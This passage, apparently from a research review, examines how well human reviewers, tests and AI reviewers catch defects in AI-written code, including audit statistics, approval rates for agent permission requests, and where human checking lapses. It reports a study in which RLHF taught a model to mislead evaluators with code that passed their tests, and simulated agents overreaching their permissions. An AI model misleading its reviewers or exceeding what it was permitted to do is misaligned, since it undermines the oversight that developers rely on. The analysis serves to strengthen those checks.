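With a failure rate of 25%, the chance of finding at least one failure in 17 audits is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or just over 99%. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest number for a quarter. If failures are rarer, the same number of audits is less likely to find one.

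| Share of work that would fail | Chance of finding a failure in 17 audits | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |

The calculation assumes that auditors pick work at random, but the proposal also lets them pick work that looks risky. This could find failures sooner, although the formula would no longer apply and the results would not represent the whole company. The calculation also assumes that the pieces are independent, and they may not be. If the 17 pieces come from only four teams, and each team understands either all of its work or none of it, the auditors in effect have four chances to find a failure instead of 17, and the probability drops to 68%.

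The formula also assumes that auditors never make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the real failures, the chance of finding one at a 25% failure rate falls from 99% to about 90%. If they wrongly fail 2% of the teams that understand their work, 17 audits at a company with no real failures would have a 29% chance of wrongly failing at least one team, which is a serious error rate for a procedure that can stop a release.

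Finding one failure is also much easier than measuring how common failures are. If one of 17 audits fails, the true failure rate could be anywhere from below 1% to almost 29%. If all 17 pass, it could still be as high as about 16%. One quarter's audits could therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but not a small decline from one quarter to the next.

No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. Nobody knows whether passing an audit would predict anything useful, either. In Balepur's experiment, students could say how their website would respond to a change but could hardly recognise their own code, so a team might explain its design well and still overlook an error in the implementation. The planned questions about implementation would have to be detailed enough to reveal such gaps in understanding.

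Expecting an audit might do more good than the audit itself. Oertel and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people stored information outside their heads and then did worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test beforehand, the loss almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the external store. Developers who expect questions about an agent's code may likewise pay more attention to it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest first piloting audits at a frontier AI company, without binding penalties. The pilot could also measure whether people in audited teams spend more time inspecting what their agents produce.

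## How often people catch AI mistakes, and when they stop checking

In the experiment with planted mutations, participants knew that the programs contained errors. Someone who receives finished code from an agent usually doesn't know whether it contains errors and must decide how hard to look. The detection rate then depends on whether people check at all and whether their checks can reveal the errors.

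### Silent defects behind a passing check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how often people catch AI mistakes and when they stop checking. They gave six short Python tasks, such as adding up a member's charges and refunds, to 36 people, most of whom rated their skills as intermediate. A coding agent wrote each function straight into the file. Participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Before they could submit a task, the code had to pass automated checks they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

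The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, failed the checks in two, and passed them in two despite a defect the checks missed. Each participant saw all three kinds of output, in varying order, so the researchers could compare how the same person behaved with each. In the billing task, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a timetable task, it merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

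Participants could hardly overlook the visible failures, because a comment explained the problem and they needed a pass to continue. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They recognised four more but didn't manage to fix them, so they detected about 45%. The share fixed ranged from 1 in 12 for the timetable defect to 9 in 12 for the billing defect, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

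The 45% detection rate is close to the 48% that Fregnan and colleagues found for bugs in a code change before coding agents existed. The participants and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the similar rates give no reason to think people are unusually bad at spotting AI's mistakes. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

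Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Kaufman and colleagues (2026), who likewise describe programmers as poor and overconfident judges of AI-written assertions (lines stating what must be true at a given point in a program).

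The researchers also looked for physical signs of careful checking, using smart glasses that tracked gaze and a watch that recorded heart rate and breathing. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often. But among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, that pattern disappeared or reversed. The watch data didn't distinguish successes from failures either.

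The time participants spent on a task was more informative than their confidence about whether they had fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they fixed it, they also spent more of their time without typing, presumably reading or thinking. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also more useful than their confidence. The 16 people who fixed the defect in one task and missed it in the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded.

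### Where the checks went wrong

Most misses happened even though participants had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they checked beyond the required step. The table shows how far their checking went in the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
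| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. Such a check can pass without testing the faulty part. In the billing task, even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have looked fine. A charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would have exposed the defect, because the program would give a total of 50 instead of 0, but the participant would still have had to notice the error.

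Participants' main difficulty was choosing a test that could reveal the defect. They fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they produced evidence that could expose it. They fixed it in 2 of the other 36, both times by reading and editing the code. The number of test runs or questions to the agent would therefore be a poor measure of detection on its own.

These were short laboratory tasks, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to deserve much effort. People responsible for a live billing system might try harder, but they would also have far more code to search and no guarantee that a short description lists every requirement.

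### What a label changes

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers are more careful when they believe an AI wrote the code. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files averaging 77 lines. In two of the files, a comment attributed certain passages to an invented AI tool and included the supposed prompt. People had actually written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out, and the researchers had added faults to it. Each passage was labelled as AI-written for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

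An eye tracker showed that participants looked longer at the labelled passages, by about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (a third) for six lines with nested conditions. The increase was negligible for passages that took little time to review. The jumps their eyes made between resting points didn't change in length. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming, so they conclude that reviewers took more time without being more thorough.

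That conclusion may be too harsh, because the length of a jump doesn't show how hard someone thinks about a line. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which time spent looking at faulty code correlated with the number of bugs found. Khojah and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question because they didn't measure how many of the faults participants found.

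In interviews, 20 participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 changed what they looked for depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it more focused on readability and style, while those who trusted it less focused on logic. Most silent defects are logic errors, so high trust could make them harder to find even if the review takes just as long.

A label also becomes less useful as AI writes more of the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by the end. Reviewers there couldn't have given all those requests extra time without falling further behind.

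### Earlier evidence of misplaced confidence

Two older experiments raised similar concerns with weaker models. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those who could use an assistant running an early OpenAI code model wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced code with fewer vulnerabilities.

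That experiment had a group without AI, so it could show that the assistant affected both security and confidence. Dissanayake and colleagues had no such group, so their 2026 results show that people can be confident and wrong when they work with an agent, but not that the agent made them more confident.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effects of training a model on human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would rate highly. The researchers asked people to judge answers from before and after this training, and gave them three to ten minutes for each.

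After the training, the model was better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programming problems. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators devised. In the formula for escaped defects, the training lowered the detection rate p without reducing the number of errors d.

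Both experiments measured these effects with older models, so they would need repeating before anyone could apply the numbers to current ones. But the mechanism in Wen's experiment doesn't depend on a weak model. Whenever people reward work that looks correct and can't tell whether it is, training can improve how the work looks more than how correct it is.

### Why people check less

Checking an agent's code takes a lot of work, partly because the person checking it didn't write it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" trying to change something as small as a font size in code an agent had written. Others said they had to review everything again each time they asked for a correction,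 because the agent might have changed other parts too.

The developers used four shortcuts to reduce this work. They read the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a library or language. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory is the riskiest shortcut, because that is where people are least able to recognise a mistake.

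People also check less after the AI has done well. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described watching the AI until it was clearly "doing a good job" and then letting it carry on. This may happen quickly. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the researchers call it suggestive, but it fits older automation research they cite, in which people monitored reliable machines less.

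Errors could become harder to catch as they become rarer. For example, if a model produces 100 defects and reviewers catch 50% of them, 50 escape. If a better model produces 50 defects but reviewers catch only 25% of them, 37.5 escape on average. In this hypothetical case, halving the number of defects reduces the number that escape by only a quarter.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) surveyed 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. These are self-reports, and the link may arise because people reasonably trust AI more, and think less hard, on tasks it does well.

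Deadlines can lead people to stop checking altogether. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee, describing a delivery due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything." In the survey, 42% said that time, fatigue or too much information sometimes led them to skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early.

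Labelling work as urgent has a subtler effect. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six patches, or small corrections, for a Java charting library. They put more visual effort into patches marked high priority and rated them as better, although the researchers had controlled for quality. They were no more likely to accept those patches, and didn't report that the label had influenced them. The label didn't impose a deadline, so the experiment didn't test how people review when they are short of time.

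Accountability can make people check more carefully. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions would depend on a correct account of how the code worked. But Khojah's participants disagreed about whether the author or the reviewer should verify AI-written code. If each expects the other to do it, the code may go unchecked. None of these studies varied how accountable people were, so they don't show how much accountability helps people catch mistakes.

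### What approval rates show

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, change a file or use an outside service. These requests provide the most direct record of how often people say yes. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of these requests, according to figures that Salerno and colleagues cite.

Their survey suggests many of these approvals are quick. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought careful reading defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

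About three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. So a high approval rate could mean that most of the agents' requests are harmless.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of which go beyond what the user asked for. If the user approves 93% of the requests, the 70 they refuse could include all 50 bad ones or none of them.

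An experiment with known bad requests is more informative. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached. When participants had to decide on every action themselves, they approved 96 of the 238 overreaching ones, or 40%. At that rate, people in the invented example would approve 20 of the 50 bad requests, and the overall approval rate could still be 93%. Participants had no real files to lose in the simulation, so people may be more careful at work. They may also become less careful after months of similar requests.

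### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking less isn't always a mistake. A check is worth its cost if

d × p × L > k

As before, d is the average number of defects per change, p is the share of them that the check finds, L is the time lost to a defect that escapes, and k is the time the check takes. The table shows the average time a check saves later if it takes 10 minutes and finds half of the defects, and if correcting a defect at this stage takes almost no time.

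| Defects per 100 changes | Saved per check if an escaped defect costs 10 hours | Saved per check if an escaped defect costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 min | 300 min |
| 5 | 15 min | 150 min |
| 1 | 3 min | 30 min |
| 0.1 | 0.3 min | 3 min |

For the less time-consuming kind of defect, the 10-minute check saves more time than it takes only if there are more than about 3.3 defects per 100 changes. At one defect per 100, checking 1,000 changes would take 167 hours and save about 50. A team would do better to use that time elsewhere, even though five more defects would escape. For the more time-consuming kind, the same check is worth making at one defect per 100 changes but not at one per 1,000.

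Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output when a feasible check would have shown the error. Under that definition, even people who sensibly skip low-value checks will occasionally overrely on AI. Habitually skipping checks that would have been worth making is a more serious problem, and the numbers in the example show how people can fall into that habit.

People estimate the defect rate, d, from the defects they find. If the true rate is five per 100 changes and their checks catch half, they see only 2.5 per 100 and mistake the changes with missed defects for successes. Their estimate is below the 3.3 per 100 at which checking becomes worthwhile, so they stop, although each 10-minute check was still saving 15 minutes on average. Once they stop checking, they find even fewer defects, and only later failures can correct their estimate.

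The person who saves the 10 minutes may not be the one who bears the loss from a missed error. If a reviewer bears only a tenth of that loss, checking is worthwhile for that reviewer only above 33 defects per 100 changes, while the organisation's threshold remains 3.3. Making reviewers more accountable narrows this gap because they then bear more of the loss.

The chance that each check exposes the defect (p) matters as much as the number of checks. Rerunning a supplied example that can't expose the defect only takes up time, so on these figures it would be better to skip it. A person who spends a little longer thinking of a test that would fail if the code were wrong may find far more defects in the same time. For the same reason, telling people to "be extra careful" is weak advice if it doesn't say what to look for.

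### Attempts to make people check better

One remedy is to make people form their own judgment before they rely on the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing the AI's explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

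The experiment used choices about meals, not code. Asking programmers to write their own solution before they see the agent's would use up most of the time the agent saves. Asking them to write down one risky case and its correct result would take less time, and it targets the step where most of Dissanayake's participants failed. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest tools that point out untested requirements and help people build tests that reveal mistakes, but didn't try any.

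After the first three tasks in the experiment, participants saw which of their solutions had been correct. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks could expose the defect, and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Their average confidence barely changed. Since everyone received the feedback, practice may explain some of the gain, and the study ended too soon to show whether the gain lasts. Such feedback also requires someone to know the right answer, which a team seldom does for new code.

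Planting known errors in real work would provide both the feedback and an occasional visible failure. But the drop from 12 in 24 to 1 in 11 suggests that such reminders might have to be frequent, and a team would have to remove every planted error before release.

Letting people set rules in advance, to reduce the decisions they face later, did worse than expected. In the experiment on permission policies, some participants first wrote four rules for how the agent should handle certain kinds of action. In an early sample of 94 people, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action, and 19 points less than people assisted by an automatic reviewer. Only 16 people in that sample had written rules, but the full experiment gave a similar result. Salerno and colleagues note that participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make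 those decisions while the agent worked.

The rule-writers approved 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them, compared with 40% for people who decided on every request. Because the rules had already filtered which requests the rule-writers saw, this difference doesn't show that writing rules made people more lenient.

Many developers would prefer fewer, better-timed interruptions from coding agents. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of these agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, yet 11 wanted the agent to consult them only at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers built an agent that learns when to ask from a developer's approvals and refusals. In a test that simulated a cautious developer's decisions, it asked at all four points where an AI model judged that it should.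 Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked at two of the four. The test involved no human reviewers, so it didn't measure whether people would catch the errors when asked.

Hedwig prompts developers less often about a kind of change after they have approved several similar ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a real preference. A developer who clicks "allow" without reading would make the tool prompt them even less often. To avoid this, the tool would need evidence that the developer had examined the change, and Dissanayake's results show that such evidence is hard to get from activity logs or confidence ratings.

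## Tests and AI reviewers in place of human readers

Human reviewers miss many defects and struggle to keep up with AI-written code, and some firms have decided to use software for the checking instead. Automated tests run the code and compare the result with the expected one, and AI reviewers read a change and report problems. Both can cover every change, since running them more often mostly takes more computing time.

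### The dispute over dropping human review

Newman and colleagues describe widely differing opinions on whether people should review code written by AI. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". OpenAI has set up agents that develop software with little or no human involvement. In a 2026 paper, Martin Monperrus announces "the end of code review", arguing that coding agents supersede human inspection. By contrast, OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, have guidelines that require a person to review every pull request. Both cite security and the need for a human to be responsible.

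Part of this disagreement is factual, and researchers can settle it by measuring how many of the defects that people catch are also caught by tests and AI reviewers. If the answer is all of them, human review adds nothing to the detection of defects. The other part is about responsibility. A customer whose data was lost can't learn from a low defect rate who accepted the change that lost it.

People also learn about a system by reviewing changes to it. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", so he hesitated to let a review agent run every day without him. A company that drops human review may therefore see little difference at first but have trouble later, when someone has to fix code that nobody has been reading.

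### What a passed test shows

A passed test shows only that the code gave the expected result for the inputs tested, whereas a formal proof covers every case that its statement describes.

Researchers have measured how often code passes its tests and is still wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems reported on GitHub, each with tests that people screened for fairness. A later project, SWE-ABS, wrote stronger tests for the same problems. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted 14,446 patches that 39 coding agents had written and that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,682 of these (18.6%).

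That share probably overestimates how many patches fail to meet the report's requirements. The stronger tests are based on the official fix, so a patch can fail them for lacking details that nobody requested. Shen and colleagues examined 60 patches that had failed only the stronger tests and reclassified eight as correct. Seven of those had failed over details such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and the eighth had failed because the test itself was broken. They also examined 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests and found that three failed on an input that no test covered.

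Tests give the strongest evidence when they existed before the change, for example when a team translates a working program into another programming language. People may have added those tests over many years, often after real failures, and the team can run the old program to check what the correct output is. An agent could then write far more code than anyone will read, and the team would still have a good check on whether the new code behaves like the original.

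A new feature has no such history. If an agent wrongly assumes that a billing program should ignore refunds, it may write code that ignores them and a test that expects them to be ignored, and the test will pass. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, cites a 2025 study in which AI-written test suites mirrored the error patterns of the model that generated them. Some developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues complained of AI-written tests that checked nothing important or fitted the code too closely. Their larger survey found no clear change in how often pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing.

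### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

AI reviewers used to be poor substitutes for people. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. The model proposed about 2.4 times as many changes as the people did but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. That model is several generations old, and the human comments covered all kinds of improvements, not just bugs.

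Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested newer models on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. A "lights-off" factory runs without people. The researchers collected 1,000 pull requests, each containing a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were merged and fixed later.

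The AI reviewer received the change, its description and a copy of the project. Nobody told it there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three AI models judged whether any of the top five described the known bug. Their judgments closely matched human judgments on a sample of 40.

| Model | Found, of bugs people had caught | Found, of bugs people had missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
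| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 45% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 72% |

Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that had escaped human review, which is a strong argument for using an AI reviewer in addition to people. A review took just under ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

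The benchmark is a weaker argument for replacing human readers with an AI reviewer than for adding one. It contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and it doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and at most a few of them could describe the known bug. The others may have been real problems that nobody had recorded, or false alarms that wasted the author's time.

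Yang and colleagues built 800 more tasks from two large private company codebases and found that the models performed up to 25.5% worse on them. Only 23% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Adjusting for that difference removed about a fifth of the gap. Some of the public projects may also have been in the models' training data, which is impossible for the private code.

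Across six leading models, the AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs and reported something about that file in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only about 8% running code. Sometimes they trusted the author's account of what the code did. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Human reviewers make a similar mistake when they read an agent's plan and assume that the code follows it.

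People were relatively better at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were relatively better at finding severe bugs and bugs that affect reliability.

### How often AI reviewers approve wrong patches

If no person is involved, the AI reviewer has to decide whether to accept a change. Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on this decision with 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original SWE-bench tests, but after the researchers corrected the labels, 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

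| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 2, 2 and 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 2, 3 and 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 2, 7 and 4 of 35 |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. The effect on a team depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. The stronger tests reject about 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. Out of 100 such patches, Opus 5.5 at high effort would reject about nine of the 17 wrong ones and five of the 83 correct ones. The share of correct patches among those accepted would rise from 83% to 91%. About a third of the rejections would be mistakes, so somebody would still have to check the rejected patches or else have the agent redo good work.

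These rates have wide margins of error because there were only two false alarms in 35. The labels are also open to dispute. An AI model that checked the 55 patches labelled wrong judged that the original report specified the tested behaviour in only six cases and did not specify it in 32. The reviewers accepted those 32 more often, and may sometimes have been right to. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, a company whose agent software uses an AI reviewer to check every change, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look weak.

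Training data may also have influenced the verdicts. Given only the problem reports, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that it could not have copied from the reports. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews that appeared to rely on memory of the fix, compared with 46% in the other reviews. This difference could arise because the patches in the first group were harder, or because a patch that resembles a remembered fix looks right at a glance.

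Stricter reviewers catch more defects but also raise more objections. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) planted 65 defects in AI-written scientific code, including invented data values, and automatic checks combined with an AI reviewer stopped 64 of them. Among the models compared as reviewers, the three that detected the most defects also rejected the most of 69 changes without a planted defect. Most of those objections identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so whether a rejection is a false alarm depends partly on how good a change has to be.

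### Rules that nobody wrote down

An AI reviewer can check code against a description, the rest of the project and what the model learned in training. If none of these contains the rule that the code breaks, the reviewer has nothing to check the code against. Zietsman tried to show this in three small experiments. Each used five short functions with one planted bug in each function, and the AI reviewed every function five times.

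Claude found all the bugs in the first experiment, which used textbook mistakes such as counting one item too many. The bugs in the second broke rules from particular trades, such as how to divide an insurance premium over part of a year. At first the comments in the code stated each rule, and Zietsman realised that Claude was just comparing the code with the comments, so he replaced them with neutral descriptions. Claude then found three of the five bugs in all five reviews and a fourth in four of them. It never found the fifth, in which the code interpolated interest rates in a way that bond markets don't use. In all five reviews it raised a different concern about that function and declared it correct.

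The third experiment added reviewers from other companies and five more trades.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
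| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function had swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. In all five reviews, Claude missed this and stated the swapped times as the official rule. Gemini caught the swap every time, so an AI reviewer from another company can help. No model caught the error in the medical codes.

Tests caught every bug in the three experiments, but Zietsman had written them knowing where the bugs were, which gave them an unfair advantage. He also never planned a comparison of the same reviewer with and without the rule, though the accidental comments come closest to one. The percentages don't apply to ordinary code because there were so few bugs, and he or AI models chose all of them for the experiments.

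A sentence such as "refunds reduce the balance" is still useful because it gives a person, a test writer and an AI reviewer something to check the code against. The most difficult cases will be rules that exist only inside one company, because no model can have learned them in training. Long-serving employees may know these rules, which is a reason to keep them reviewing the code that depends on them.

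### What AI comments do to human reviewers

Many teams use an AI reviewer to assist a human one. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps. The researchers planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a review by GPT-4. In a third condition, participants started from a review that named every planted problem, and the researchers told them that an AI had written it.

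| | No AI review | Review by GPT-4 | Review naming every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With GPT-4's help, reviewers reported more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They did not find more of the planted problems, which two outside developers had rated as the most serious. They mostly commented on the places GPT-4 pointed to, and on average they kept 89% of its comments. They saved no time in either condition with a prepared review, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. Their confidence didn't change.

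GPT-4's reviews had covered 42% of the planted problems on average. If people had then searched as well as they did alone, they would have found half of the rest, for a total of about 71%. The actual total was 50%, so they found only about 14% of the problems GPT-4 had missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages and medians. The AI's comments seem to have replaced much of the reviewers' own search.

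GPT-4 is old, and a better model would list more of the serious problems. Reviewers given a complete list usually ended up with all the problems. But a better list could make people less inclined to look beyond it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. This follows the same principle as the experiments in which people relied less on AI after first committing to a decision.

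A trial at Meta also found that AI output can give reviewers more work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) studied a tool that drafts a fix when a reviewer comments on a code change. In October and November 2024, Meta randomly assigned changes to get fixes from GPT-4o or none. The fixes were meant for the people who wrote the changes, but reviewers were checking them too. Changes with the fixes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them, according to the results table (the text gives 5.5% for both).

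Meta then hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them. In a second randomized trial, neither measure changed significantly. The company could therefore keep the tool without slowing review, but the trials didn't measure whether the extra checking had caught bad fixes.

Developers have a better opinion of AI assistance. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% said that AI had sped up their reviewing and 11% that it had slowed it down, while 78% thought it had improved the quality and 4% thought it had reduced it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, also preferred reviews that opened with the AI's comments, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The models of 2026 may well save time where those of 2024 did not. But people have misjudged their own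 speed with AI before, and those who used it for review at Microsoft did not find it easier to keep up. No experiment has repeated Tufano's design with a current model.

### Adding an AI reviewer to the formula

An AI reviewer adds another filter to the formula for escaped defects:

expected escaped defects = N × d × (1 − c × p) × (1 − a × q)

N, d, c and p mean the same as before, and c and p describe the human review. The new terms are a, the share of changes the AI reviews, and q, the share of defects it finds. The last bracket is the share of defects that remains after the AI review.

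The share of pull requests that get an AI review varies widely. At the company that set out to double its output, 84% of pull requests had one by the end. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents in public projects and found an AI review on only 8.8% of them, though its method misses reviews that leave no recognisable trace.

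Multiplying the two brackets assumes that human and AI review are independent. For coverage, this means the AI is as likely to review a change people skipped as one they read. If people and the AI each review a random 80% of changes, 4% get no review, but if both review the same 80%, 20% get none.

Independence also means that the AI finds the same share of the defects that people missed as of those they caught. But Yang and colleagues found that Opus 5 caught 80% of the bugs that people had caught and only 64% of those they had missed, because a bug that is hard for a person tends to be hard for the model too. People had caught half of the bugs in the benchmark and Opus 5 found 72%, so if they were independent, they would together have found 86%. They actually found 82%, so 18% of the bugs escaped instead of 14%.

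This can change how many defects escape each month, as the example of the invented team from the beginning shows. The team merges 3,000 changes containing 600 defects, reviews 80% of the changes and finds 45% of the defects in them, so 384 escape. Now an AI reviewer checks every change, with detection rates taken from the benchmark.

| Assumption | Escaped defects per month |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 384 |
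| Human and AI review, independent | 108 |
| The AI finds 64% of what human reviewers missed, and 72% in changes that nobody read | 128 |
| Human reviewers see the AI's comments first and find only 14% of what it missed | 150 |
| AI review only | 169 |

On these figures, the AI reviewer stops more defects than the people do, and the case for StrongDM's rule looks better than its critics might expect. Escaped defects would triple without the AI and rise by about a third without the people. If people only check the AI's list, they add very little.

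The detection rates are the weak point of that argument. Most of the benchmark's public bugs that count in the AI's favour are ones that reviewers or users could describe clearly. If the AI found only half of all defects, as it might on a large private codebase, 300 would go undetected without human review. Tests also come before review and remove many of the easier defects. The patches in the Django experiment had already passed their tests, and the best AI setting caught only 55% of the wrong ones. A team therefore has to measure each check on the defects that earlier checks let through.

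### Why more AI reviewers may not help

A team could respond by adding a second and a third AI reviewer, which works well in theory. If people miss half of the defects and each AI reviewer misses 30% of those that remain, three AI reviewers reduce the share that goes undetected to about 1%.

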